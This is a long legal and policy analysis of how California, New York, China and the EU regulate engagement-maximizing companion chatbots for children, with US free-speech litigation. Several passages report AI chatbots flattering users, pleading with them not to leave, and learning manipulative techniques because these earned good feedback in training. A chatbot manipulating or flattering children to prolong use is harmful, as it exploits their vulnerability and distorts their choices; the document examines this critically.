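Washington and Colorado chose narrower targets than New York. Washington's HB 2225 addresses manipulative engagement techniques, and Colorado's HB 1263 addresses unpredictable rewards. California had dropped a restriction on such rewards from SB 243. The bill's supporters tried to restore it in 2026, when the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked for SB 1119 to ban variable rewards intended to increase a child's engagement, but the legislature didn't adopt the ban.

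A rule about techniques avoids the puzzle in New York's clause (k), because a technique is something a chatbot can use in a conversation. Like a content rule, though, it can fail to cover a technique that a chatbot learns in training and nobody has named. Rewards at unpredictable intervals are easier to identify, but they matter more in games and reading apps than in a companion chatbot whose main reward is its conversation.

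The table classifies the main clauses by what an enforcer would need to examine.

| Clause | Kind of rule | Fate |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243 draft: unpredictable rewards | Feature | Removed before passage |
| SB 243 draft: "encouraging increased engagement" | Content | Removed before passage |
| SB 243: break reminder every three hours | Feature | In force until January 2027 |
| AB 1064: optimizing engagement over guardrails | Content, in the language of an objective rule | Vetoed |
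| SB 1119 draft: sycophancy "for the primary purpose" of optimizing engagement | Content, with an objective as one element | Removed before passage |
| SB 1119: disproportionate praise, discouraging breaks | Content | Starts July 2027 |
| SB 1119: time limits, notifications, memory | Feature | Starts July 2027 |
| SB 1119: assessing and mitigating harms | Outcome | Starts July 2027 |
| S9051B: flattery, emotional appeals | Feature, defined by content | Starts January 2027 |
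| S9051B, clause (k): outputs that optimize engagement | Feature, in the language of an objective rule | Starts January 2027 |
| Washington's HB 2225: manipulative engagement techniques | Content or feature, depending on the technique | Enacted |
| Colorado's HB 1263: unpredictable rewards | Feature | Enacted |

Legislators took the language of optimization from accounts of how companies train chatbots, but applied it to the chatbots' replies, which a parent or prosecutor can see. This makes a case easier to start, since it needs only a transcript. It also lets a company defend itself by discussing one reply at a time, even though the evidence of optimization lies in thousands of replies and in the decision about which of them to reward.

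In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent a letter to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Chai, that came closer to addressing what chatbots are trained to maximize. Among other safeguards, they asked the companies to "separate revenue optimization from decisions about model safety" and to judge leaders on safety as well as growth. The separation would affect who makes safety decisions but would not restrict which measures they use. At OpenAI, it might have given the team that worried about the April update's tone a veto over the launch. The letter has no legal force, and neither California nor New York made the separation a legal requirement.

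### Limits on children's data

The strongest American constraint on training may come from privacy rules that don't mention engagement. SB 1119 forbids an operator to use a child's personal information from the chatbot except as necessary to provide or maintain a service the child requested, protect safety and security, or comply with the law.

When a child asks a chatbot for a story, the company has to process her message to answer it. It can do so without recording that she left after the fourth reply, labelling that reply as unengaging and training a reward model on the label. Read strictly, the clause therefore stops a company from training on Californian children's behaviour in this way, as Chai did with its users. An A/B test on children's return visits might also violate the clause, because the company would be using records of their behaviour to choose a product.

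Companies will answer that training is part of how they "maintain" a chatbot. They can also point out that the legislature didn't include the express ban on training with children's conversations that the Center for AI and Digital Policy had requested. But the legislature also chose not to write in permission to use the data to *improve* products. After the industry coalition complained that the June draft authorized no use of children's data at all, the legislature enacted a short list of permitted uses that leaves out research and development.

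A company could also remove identifying details from the conversations and argue that the clause's limit no longer applies. SB 1119 takes its definition of personal information from the state's general privacy law, which excludes aggregate and properly de-identified data. Removing these details is difficult with companion chatbots because children's conversations are full of names, schools and family quarrels, but Meta's filters show that companies already attempt it.

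Only public prosecutors can enforce this limit, because the law gives families no right to sue over it. The penalties could still be large. If a company negligently trained on the conversations of 10,000 children, the maximum for one violation per child would be

10,000 × $5,000 = $50 million

New York adopted a similar rule before its chatbot law. The Child Data Protection Act bars online services from collecting, using, sharing or selling the personal data of anyone under 18 without informed consent, unless this is strictly necessary for the purpose of the website, according to Orleans Hub's *Governor signs legislation to restrict addictive social media* (2024). Violations carry penalties of up to $5,000 each, as Brooklyn Paper reports. Training on a child's reactions should fail the demanding "strictly necessary" test. But unlike California's clause, the Act makes an exception for consent,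 and a teenager who wants to get to her chatbot may agree to any terms she is shown first.

Neither state's data rule stops a company from optimizing a chatbot on adults' behaviour and then offering it to children.

### Congress and the states

Congress has left most regulation of chatbots for minors to the states. The best-known federal bill on the subject is the GUARD Act. As introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in October 2025, it would have barred companies from offering AI companions to minors. A ban on access belongs to none of the four kinds of rule. It would keep minors from using AI companions, whatever those products were trained to maximize, but it wouldn't regulate the training objective of any other product. Its effect would therefore depend mostly on how the law defined a companion. A general assistant trained to maximize return visits could remain available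 to children if it fell outside the definition.

A federal statute could also override, or pre-empt, the state laws. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, ABC News reports. His executive order of December 2025 asked for a proposal to Congress that would pre-empt many state AI laws but spare those on child safety. An executive order can't repeal a state's statute, so California's and New York's laws stand unless Congress acts or a court strikes them down on constitutional grounds. If Congress does act, the breadth of any child safety exception will matter. A time limit for children is obviously a child safety law, but a rule about reward models and A/B tests might look more like regulation of AI development, even if its only purpose was to protect children. The drafters of such a rule would be wise to state that purpose in the text.

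## Chinese and European rules on manipulative design

China and the European Union have written rules about AI companies' aims, which California and New York have largely avoided doing. China forbids providers of companion services from aiming to make users addicted. The EU forbids AI systems that exploit a child's vulnerabilities if they are meant to distort the child's behaviour or have that effect, but only if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

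### China's ban on aiming at addiction

On April 10, 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and four other government bodies issued the Interim Measures on human-like AI interaction, which took effect on July 15. China already limited minors' video game time, and several events had drawn attention to chatbots. According to *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (董 and 汪, 2026), Chinese media reported in June 2025 that AI chat apps had induced a ten-year-old girl to cut her wrists. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) cites a survey of more than 8,500 minors in which over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people.

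The Measures cover services that simulate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating to provide "sustained emotional interaction". They exclude customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and research if these involve no such interaction. A tutor that only teaches fractions is therefore exempt, but one that also keeps asking a child about her quarrel with her sister might not be.

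Article 10 contains the clause closest to a rule on what a product is trained to maximize. Providers may not make it a "service objective" to replace social interaction, control users' psychology or induce addiction and dependence, according to the full translation in シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026). The December 2025 draft used the phrase "design objectives", according to the translation in Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* The regulators also removed the word "design" from the rest of the article, so a provider's safety duties now begin at deployment instead of at the design stage. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) summarizes the clause as a ban on designing services for these ends, although the final text no longer mentions design.

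The new wording could broaden or narrow the rule. A "service objective" might include choices made after launch, such as which version of a chatbot to keep after an A/B test. Companies could otherwise have claimed that these choices were not design. But the term might also cover only the purpose a company declares for its service, which would leave out any aim of addicting children because no company declares one.

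The regulators made other changes between the two texts:

| Subject | December 2025 draft | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Flattery | Not mentioned | Providers may not "excessively" cater to users |
| Companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | Virtual partners and relatives banned, other services need parental consent under 14 |
| Simulated relatives for elderly users | Banned | No specific ban |
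| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all interaction data | Separate consent only for sensitive personal information |
| After two hours of continuous use | Reminder to pause | Reminder to watch the time |
| Fines under the Measures themselves | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The Chinese text of the clause on flattery lists catering excessively to users, inducing dependence or addiction, and damaging their real relationships, but does not make clear whether all of these must occur together (郭, 2026, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行*). Latham & Watkins use "and" before the last item, while the English version in Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) uses "or". An official would have to show damage to a child's real relationships if "and" is right, but flattery alone would be enough if "or" is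 right.

### What the Measures do for children

Article 14 prohibits providers from offering anyone under 18 a virtual partner, a virtual relative or a similar intimate relationship. Because it bans a type of product, it applies however the company trained the chatbot. It doesn't clearly cover a virtual best friend, so a company could replace a teenager's virtual boyfriend with a devoted friend trained to prolong conversations. Only the vaguer rules on dependence would then apply.

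Providers of the services that remain legal must try to identify minors and switch them to a minor mode. This mode must offer time limits and periodic reminders of reality, and let guardians receive safety alerts, see a summary of the child's use, block particular characters and restrict spending.

Article 19 also addresses the kind of farewells that kept adults chatting in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment. When a user asks to leave by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, the provider must stop promptly and may not obstruct the exit by continuing the conversation. If a ten-year-old types "bye", replying "Please don't leave, I need you!" or promising one more thing would seem to violate the article. "I have to go to dinner" less clearly counts as a request to leave. The article would allow a cliffhanger that comes before the child thinks of leaving.

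The draft's limit on training data would have done more to change what companies optimize. It required a user's separate consent before a company could train on any interaction data. In *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, Singer and Sheehan (2026) called this a major blow to companies, which could previously use such data unless users opted out, and predicted that regulators would soften it. Regulators did, by requiring separate consent only for sensitive personal information. Chinese privacy law treats all personal information about children under 14 as sensitive, so a company still needs a guardian's separate consent to train on a 12-year-old's conversations. But a record showing that a 15-year-old kept typing after a certain reply is probably not sensitive, and a company could use it to label the reply as engaging, as Chai did.

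### Safety assessments, fines and the first weeks of enforcement

A provider must assess a service's safety and report to the provincial regulator when it launches the service, adds human-like features or makes major technical changes. It must also do so when the service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. Latham & Watkins interpret the launch requirement as a duty to report before launch. The assessment covers the handling of training data, users' ages, how long they spend on the service, protections for minors and the response to emergencies. Provincial officials review the reports every year and can inspect a company that hasn't done its assessment properly.

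The regulator will therefore learn how long children use a companion, but the list doesn't require the company to report what it trained the companion to maximize. The draft would have required companies to assess how they had implemented a range of articles, including the ban on addictive design objectives, but the final text dropped this item. A separate article still requires providers to have a system for auditing their algorithms, and officials can ask for other information they consider important.

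The fines are small. A company that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000). If the violation endangers someone's life or health and harm results, the maximum is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000). If other Chinese laws set penalties for the violation, those apply first. Officials can also order a company to stop offering the service, which should worry a successful company far more than the fine.

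The rules had a large impact before they came into force. Reporters from 南都N视频, a Chinese newspaper's video service, tested companion apps in the spring and found that users could skip the youth mode with one tap (*拟人化互动服务之变*, 2026). One character told a user in junior high school that it was never too early for love. After the reports, local officials pressed the maker of an app called EchoMe to withdraw it from app stores. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent closed the features that offered users customized characters in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of China's largest general assistants.

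Zhang Linghan, a law professor quoted in the same account, said that users had created too many characters for the platforms to check each one for forbidden emotional features, so closing the whole feature was safer. A commentator in that account said that Shanghai's regulators had removed 14,000 characters that broke the rules. These closures show that the Measures can change products, but they don't show that any company changed what it trains its models to maximize. The closures also drew a complaint from one person who claimed to be a minor and said an app had restricted a character they had paid for, according to 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*.

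Age checks were still easy to get around a month later. 新京报's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), a newspaper report from August, describes a ninth-grader with three adult accounts and one minor account on the same companion app. The minor mode offered her stories about friendship, while the adult mode offered mostly romance and had no time limit. According to 彭 (2026), in *AI伴侣乱象调查续*, the regulator announced a four-month campaign in July to protect minors online, which includes checks on how users enter and leave minor mode and whether that mode contains addictive features.

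### Political content and official discretion

The Measures also control what companion chatbots may say about politics. Article 8 forbids content that incites subversion of the state, spreads rumours, conflicts with socialist core values or promotes "historical nihilism", the Communist Party's term for accounts of history that undermine its own. Training data must also conform to socialist core values. A storytelling companion for children must follow these rules as well as those on dependence, and the same officials enforce both.

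Neither set of rules has a measurable threshold. Zhang said that there is no quantified standard for deciding when a chatbot is inducing addiction, or when a user's distress requires a person to intervene. 董 and 汪, two legal scholars at Xiamen University, add that "emotional interaction" is vague and that the final text dropped the draft's definition of a provider. The final text therefore leaves unclear whether a company that only supplies the underlying model has the same duties as the company that runs the app.

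Chinese officials can summon a company's head for a talk, demand corrections and suspend a service without first persuading a court that the company broke the rules. If they disliked a chatbot's politics, they could accuse it of encouraging dependence, and the company would have no agreed measure of dependence to use in its defence. The duty to detect extreme emotions and contact guardians also requires companies to analyse what users confide, a particular risk in China because some of what they confide could be politically dangerous.

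Technical standards could narrow this discretion. Singer and Sheehan describe a proposal by Hong Yanqing, a member of the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards. An exchange would count as emotional interaction if it met two of three conditions: the system actively recognizes the user's emotions, what it recognizes affects its replies, and it uses a structured empathetic style. An exchange in which an AI tutor detects a child's frustration and switches to an easier problem would therefore count, even if the tutor never said anything warm. The proposal makes the rules' scope easier to check but doesn't define addiction.

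The ban on addictive objectives doesn't depend on the political provisions, so another country could adopt it without them. That country would still have to decide what evidence proves that a company was aiming at addiction.

### Article 5 of the EU's AI Act

Two prohibitions in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, in effect since February 2025, could apply to a child's chatbot. The first covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that appreciably impair a person's ability to make an informed decision. The second covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. The second suits children better because a regulator doesn't have to identify a manipulative technique or determine what a child would have decided if informed.

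To prove a violation of the second prohibition, a regulator has to establish three things:

- the system exploits a vulnerability due to the child's age
- it does so "with the objective, or the effect, of materially distorting" the child's behaviour
- this causes significant harm to the child or someone else, or is reasonably likely to

Because of the word "or" in the second condition, there is no need to prove what the company intended. The third condition still applies, so even a company that set out to distort children's behaviour violates the article only if significant harm resulted or was reasonably likely.

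The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give the example of an AI toy that keeps a child interested by rewarding increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. Another example is a game that analyses each child's behaviour and offers personalized, unpredictable rewards that encourage compulsive play. The guidelines connect this kind of game to lost sleep, poor concentration, worse schoolwork and social difficulties. They also warn that systems that simulate human emotions can foster unhealthy attachment in children and manipulate how long children use them.

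These examples are close to the products that worry American legislators. The guidelines accept that harm can build up slowly, as in the game example, and that children may be seriously harmed by something that would have little effect on an adult. They also consider unplanned manipulation, for instance when a model learns manipulative techniques because they earn good feedback during training. This happened in Williams and colleagues' simulations. However, the guidelines aren't binding, and the EU's Court of Justice ultimately decides what the article means.

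As with the FTC's unfairness test, harm would be hard to prove because there is little evidence on children. It is also unclear how the harm condition applies to rare harm. Suppose a million children use a companion and one in a thousand becomes seriously dependent on it. About a thousand children would almost certainly be harmed. But Article 5 refers to harm to "that person or another person", and a company would argue that a 0.1% chance of harm to each child isn't reasonably likely. A regulator could answer that the system is almost certain to harm someone. That reading better fits the purpose of a ban on dangerous products, but a regulator would be more likely to win if it waited for identified victims.

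Violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €70 million, more than two thousand times the largest fine in China's Measures.

Some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as "high-risk" systems, according to *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026). Companies would then have to assess and document a companion's risks before selling it, and regulators could act without first proving harm. Italy's data protection authority has already fined the maker of Replika, a companion app, €5 million under privacy law.

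### Addictive design on online platforms

The EU's rules on social media come closer to regulating what companies optimize. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms that children can use must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on how to do this recommend turning off autoplay, push notifications and rewards for daily use by default. They also advise platforms to choose content for minors mainly by explicit signals, such as topics a child has selected, and to rely less on behaviour, such as how long the child watched a video.

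This advice is the nearest European counterpart to a rule on objectives, since it distinguishes between the measures that a recommendation system may use. The choice of replacement measure also matters. OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings, which are an explicit signal, helped make ChatGPT flatter its users. Under the guidelines, platforms shouldn't push children towards AI chatbots built into their services. But the platform rules cover services that spread users' content to the public, so a standalone companion that talks privately with one child probably isn't a platform.

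The Commission's main case on addictive design concerns TikTok. It opened an investigation in February 2024 and announced preliminary findings two years later. It said TikTok had not properly assessed how infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and highly personalized recommendations could harm users, including minors. It also said the company had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how much time minors spent on the app at night and how often users opened it. The Commission considered TikTok's screen-time reminders too easy to dismiss, and suggested that the company disable infinite scrolling over time, introduce effective breaks and change its recommendation system. TikTok rejected the findings. If the final decision goes against TikTok, the Commission could fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

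The Commission's legal theory avoids the hardest questions in Article 5. The largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks of their design, so the Commission doesn't have to show that TikTok intended to addict anyone or that the app harmed a particular child. It treats night-time use, which a company would normally try to increase, as evidence against TikTok because the company should have investigated it as a warning sign. A comparable duty for chatbots would give regulators a use for the figures on time spent that China already collects.

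An earlier case ended faster. In 2024 TikTok withdrew a program in France and Spain that gave users points for watching videos and inviting friends, and promised not to bring it back to the EU. The Commission made the promise binding 105 days after opening the case. The rewards program was separate and easy to remove, whereas infinite scrolling and personalized recommendations are core to the main app.

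Regulators have also tried to list addictive techniques. *Addictive patterns in the processing of personal data* (2024), from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), includes shaming, fear of missing out and toying with emotion. Companion apps have used all three in their farewells to users, although the list covers online services in general. Such a list helps an inspector recognize a companion app's plea as an addictive technique, but like Washington's rule on techniques, it can't cover ones that nobody has named.

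The Commission plans to fill some of these gaps with a Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would address addictive design, manipulative interfaces and unfair personalization. It consulted the public between July and October 2025, and its work program scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The Parliament and the national governments then have to agree on a text, so any new duties are probably years away. In November 2025 the Parliament passed a non-binding resolution asking for a ban on engagement-based recommendation systems for minors. That ban would be a true objective rule if the new law included it, but it is written for feeds of videos and posts. A chatbot that composes its own replies doesn't recommend anything in the usual sense, so the drafters would have to mention chatbots explicitly to cover them.

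### Which wording is easier to evade

China's Article 10 and the EU's Article 5 give different results in four hypothetical cases.

| What happened | China's ban on addictive objectives | The EU's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| A memo sets the goal of making teenagers dependent, but the chatbot is dull and they leave | Violation | Probably none, because harm is unlikely |
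| A company rewards long conversations, and children go to bed an hour later | Depends on whether officials equate long conversations with addiction | Distortion is plausible, significant harm doubtful |
| The chatbot learned to plead from novels, nobody rewarded long conversations, and a child stops sleeping and seeing her friends | None, though the ban on inducing dependence may apply | Violation, if the regulator can prove exploitation and cause |
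| A company maximizes monthly return visits and calls this a measure of usefulness, and a few children become dependent | Depends on how officials interpret the company's aim | Depends on whether harm to a few is enough |

An official applying China's ban needs evidence of purpose, ideally an explicit memo. The published records of Chai, Meta and OpenAI refer to enjoyment, breadth of engagement and daily users, and contain no plan to addict anyone. A company can sincerely pursue such goals and still produce the same chatbot as one that wanted users to become dependent. On paper, the Chinese wording is therefore easier to evade than the European wording, because a company only has to describe its objective in respectable terms.

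A Chinese company would be unwise to rely on that. Officials can infer a forbidden aim from hours of use or a character's behaviour, and the company has little chance of getting their decision overturned. Much of the rule's force therefore comes from officials' discretion. In a country where companies can challenge regulators in court, the same wording would be much weaker unless it named the measures that count as aiming at addiction.

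Renaming its goal doesn't help a company in Europe, because the effect on children is enough to establish distortion. The company would instead dispute the harm, using sceptics' arguments about chatbots and loneliness. Those arguments are serious, so the European rule is harder to enforce, though it is also harder to evade.

Removing the harm condition would make enforcement easier, but "effect" would then cover too much, including a good reading app that changes how a child spends her evening. A regulator would need another way to distinguish that app from one that exploits her.

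## Free speech and liability in American courts

An American version of the Chinese or European rules would have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge freedom of speech. A company could challenge the rules before being fined by asking a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops officials from enforcing a law while the case continues. A rule about reward models and A/B tests wouldn't ban any particular statement by a chatbot, but legislators would adopt it to change what chatbots say to children. The outcome would depend on whether judges saw it as a rule about speech, conduct or product design.

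### Levels of scrutiny

Courts apply strict scrutiny to a law that restricts speech because of its content. The state has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that no less restrictive measure would work, and few laws meet this standard. Courts apply intermediate scrutiny to a law that restricts speech regardless of its content. The state then has to show that the law serves an important interest and does not restrict substantially more speech than necessary. A law that regulates only conduct needs little more than a reasonable connection to a legitimate purpose.

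A state law that banned chatbots from begging children to stay, with lines such as "Please don't leave, I need you!", would restrict speech by its content. A limit of one hour per session would apply regardless of what the chatbot said. A ban on rewarding a model for keeping children in a conversation might count as regulation of product design, because the reward does not depend on what the replies mean.

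The company would answer that it uses the reward to decide what its chatbot says. It would add that the state objects to the reward because of the pleas and flattery it produces, and a law with that motive can trigger strict scrutiny even if its text is neutral. This is another reason for a legislature to justify its rule as a way to protect children's time and choices.

### Violent video games

A law is unlikely to survive strict scrutiny if the evidence for it is weak. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a California law against selling or renting violent video games to minors. California argued that games differ from books because the player takes part. The majority replied that readers had long been able to choose their own path through a story, and it refused to create a new exception to First Amendment protection for violent speech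 directed at children.

In *Brown*, California's studies mostly showed correlations. The state's main expert conceded that the effects of violent games were about as large as those of violence on television, and that cartoons had produced the same effects. The Court held that the state bears the risk of uncertainty, so ambiguous proof isn't enough. Canada's Supreme Court did nearly the opposite, letting Quebec draw a reasonable line where the science conflicted. The evidence that chatbots harm children is no stronger than California's was, so a rule on what children's AI products are trained to maximize would probably fail strict scrutiny.

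The best argument for a more lenient test is that a rule against maximizing return visits would apply regardless of a product's content. It would cover a fractions tutor and a virtual boyfriend equally, whereas the video game law depended on what a game depicted.

### How California defines an addictive feed

This argument has reached the courts through California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act (SB 976). The 2024 law bars online services from giving a minor an "addictive feed" without a parent's verified consent. It also requires services to offer parents a tool that limits such feeds to an hour a day by default.

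A feed is addictive if it selects or ranks several pieces of media "generated or shared by users" based on information about the user or her device, according to *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (Davila, 2026). The exceptions include private messages, media from creators she has asked to see, and information that the service doesn't persistently associate with her. The definition doesn't mention engagement, which leads to some odd results:

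| What the service shows a child | Does it maximize engagement? | Is it an "addictive feed"? |
|---|---|---|
| Users' videos, ranked by the chance that she will keep watching, given her history | Yes | Yes |
| Users' videos about fractions, ranked by what her past answers suggest she needs | No | Yes |
| Users' videos, ranked by how long the average person watches them | Yes | No |
| Chatbot replies, ranked by the chance that she will answer | Yes | No, because a model generates them |

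SB 976 limits the information a service may use, but not what it may maximize. The law still makes some objectives harder to pursue, because a company can't maximize an individual child's viewing time very well without knowing what she has watched.

### What the Ninth Circuit decided

NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, sued to block the law. In September 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, declined to block most of it in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (Nelson, 2025). The trial court had already blocked two provisions, and California didn't appeal that part of the ruling.

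| Provision | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Parental consent for personalized feeds | Not blocked | NetChoice couldn't sue for its members without their participation, and hadn't shown how the law applies to other services |
| Hiding the number of likes from minors | Blocked | It restricts a particular message and fails strict scrutiny |
| Private accounts by default | Not blocked | It ignores content and survives intermediate scrutiny |
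| Age checks from 2027 | Undecided | The state hadn't written the details |
| Limits on notifications | Blocked by the trial court | No appeal |
| Yearly public count of minors using a service | Blocked by the trial court | No appeal |

The court's treatment of the two default settings shows how much the level of scrutiny matters. Under the first, a service could tell a child that others had reacted to a post, but not how many. The court treated this as a ban on one message and thought California could have encouraged voluntary filters instead. Under the second, children's accounts were private. The court accepted as logical that a smaller audience would reduce screen time and habit-forming use, and didn't demand the kind of proof that California had lacked in the video game case.

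NetChoice also argued that "addictive" was too vague. The court disagreed because the law defines an addictive feed without relying on that word. A rule on training objectives would have the same defence if it listed the measures it covered, such as return visits and messages per session. New York's engagement clause lacks that defence because it leaves its key terms undefined.

The platforms argued that requiring them to publish a count of minors was compelled speech. A company could make the same argument against a law requiring it to publish what it optimizes. A requirement to report this confidentially to a regulator might be easier to defend.

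### Algorithms that respond only to behaviour

The Ninth Circuit didn't decide whether a personalized feed is speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the leading precedent, the Supreme Court said that platforms express themselves when they remove or demote posts under their own standards. But the Court didn't address feeds that respond "solely to how users act online". In a separate opinion, Justice Barrett asked how courts should treat an algorithm that simply shows each user whatever it predicts the user will like.

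Nelson described a spectrum on which an algorithm that carries out human editorial directions is more likely to be expressive, while one that only gives people what they appear to want probably isn't. Courts must examine each platform's algorithm individually, so Meta, Google and TikTok brought separate challenges. TikTok argued that its main feed is its own editorial speech (Rijo, 2026, *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*).

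Judge Edward Davila refused all three companies an injunction on August 5, 2026. The companies said that their feeds convey a message like "we think you will find this interesting". Davila replied that a predictive model, not the company, determines what "this" is. He called a personalized feed "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests". In his example, a platform shows someone cat videos because that person seems interested in them, not because its executives think cats are good. Removing hate speech is different because people at the company wrote a standard that expresses a moral judgment.

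The companies also pointed out that human employees had chosen engagement as the algorithm's objective. Davila found that the companies hadn't shown this choice to be expressive in itself. This is the most helpful finding so far for a rule on what products can be trained to maximize, because it separates the choice of objective from the messages that result.

A weakness in his reasoning is that a feed maximizing viewing time may show a child whatever she can't stop watching, which isn't always what interests her. California says such feeds are addictive, and it is hard to see why a feed that only mirrored her interests would be. The state could make its argument without the mirror metaphor, because a system can influence people without expressing an opinion.

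Calvert, in *A California Showdown Over Platforms' Expressive Rights* (2026), sees the decision as harming both platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. On the second point, Davila reasoned that minors can still search for it. His ruling is preliminary, and he noted that more facts could change the outcome. He later refused to suspend the feed rules during the appeals (MLex, *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law*, 2026). TikTok's appeal was still pending in November, so the Ninth Circuit may still reject his view of what a feed is.

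### From feeds to chatbots

A chatbot is a harder case than a feed because the company's own model writes the story that a companion tells a child. A judge can call TikTok a conduit for other people's videos. Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* describes a possible trade-off for platforms that add their own content. They would lose some protection under Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields companies from liability for what users post, but their content should gain protection as the company's expression. The law firm adds that Davila's order casts doubt on whether courts will accept this trade-off.

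The industry's best precedent against a rule on training objectives may be *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011). The Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of data on doctors' prescriptions to market drugs to them. Davila distinguished the case because the salespeople were plainly communicating a message, and the data made it more persuasive. If a chatbot's replies are speech, a ban on using children's reactions to shape them looks more like Vermont's law than SB 976 does. A state could respond that Vermont's law singled out marketing, while the state's rule would apply to every subject.

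Nelson's spectrum also suggests that a rule limited to measures of user behaviour would be easier to defend than one that also restricted what companies' annotators may prefer. Chai's reward model learned from whether users kept typing, without any human judgment about the replies. Meta's annotators compared replies and chose the more engaging one, which is closer to what an editor does.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

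Megan Garcia brought the first major case on whether chatbot output is speech after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, killed himself in February 2024. He had spent months talking with a character from *Game of Thrones* on Character.AI. Garcia sued the app's developer, its founders and Google in federal court in Florida. Her claims included product liability, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and intentional infliction of emotional distress. In Senate testimony in 2025, she criticized design choices such as a memory "that captures a psychiatric profile of our kids".

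The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case, partly on First Amendment grounds. They compared the app's characters to the computer-controlled characters in video games, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). That comparison would have given the chatbot the First Amendment protection that *Brown* gave video games.

On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. According to Legal Newsline, she wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why words strung together by a language model are speech, and that she was "not prepared" to hold that they are. She dismissed the claim of intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the product liability claims to continue insofar as they concerned defects in the app and not the ideas expressed in it.

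Conway said she wasn't prepared to decide "at this stage" that chatbots have free speech rights, which many accounts reduce to a ruling that they have none. She also found that the company could assert its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, according to Middle Tennessee State University. A state defending a chatbot law would therefore still have to justify any limits on children's access to speech, even if the company itself had no right to speak.

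Her distinction between defects and ideas fits a rule about what a product is trained to maximize. A reward for longer conversations is part of the product's design, just as a missing age check is, and a jury could judge it without deciding whether any particular sentence in those conversations was acceptable.

Free speech advocates think Conway was wrong. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her analysis cursory and notes that courts have rejected similar claims against other media for decades. She said little about why a story should lose protection when a machine writes it, and the child reading it may not notice a difference. The company had no automatic right to an immediate appeal, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling. Other judges do not have to follow it.

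Before the settlement, Character.AI had announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters from November 25, 2025, and offer them other features, such as interactive stories. The lawsuits probably contributed to the decision, although senators had also just proposed banning AI companions for minors. The company dealt with the risk by withdrawing its main product from children, which doesn't show that it changed what it trains the product to maximize.

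### Challenges to the newer state laws

Technology companies filed several more First Amendment suits in the autumn of 2026. NetChoice challenged a Vermont law and New York's SAFE for Kids Act, which restricts addictive feeds (Dickerson 2026, *NetChoice sues N.Y, Vermont over kids’ online laws*). It also sued over New York's mandatory warning labels for social media, which Foster (2026) describes in *NetChoice Sues New York* as forcing websites to speak for the state. A court has already blocked a similar requirement in Colorado (Law360, *NetChoice Sues To Halt NY's Social Media Warning Law*). California's warning labels also face a challenge (Bilyk 2026, *‘No 1st Amend exception for CA’*).

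These suits concern social media, but the same arguments would apply to the chatbot laws. New York's list of unsafe features would be easy to challenge because it forbids particular messages, such as flattery and claims to be alive. California's limits on session length should be easier to defend because they apply regardless of content. New York's engagement clause may be the most vulnerable to a free speech challenge because the legislature wrote it as a rule about outputs. A rule about reward models might avoid that challenge.

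Courts may also be growing more tolerant of laws that protect minors. In June 2026 the Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio in a case about its restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick (2026), in *Netchoice stories*, attributes the decision to a moral panic and says the court ignored evidence that the issue is more complicated.

### The verdicts against social media companies

A state could also make companies pay for the harm they cause, without regulating what their products are trained to maximize. Two juries ordered companies to pay in March 2026. In Los Angeles, jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a 20-year-old woman who had used their products since childhood. In New Mexico, a jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law.

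The Los Angeles case is stronger evidence against engagement targets than the New Mexico case, which was mainly about sexual exploitation and misleading claims of safety. In Los Angeles, the woman's lawyers showed the jury emails from 2014 and 2015 in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, set goals for increasing the time people spent on the company's apps. He testified that Meta had since abandoned such goals. The emails proved that the goals had existed, but the jury didn't single them out in its verdict as the cause of the woman's injuries.

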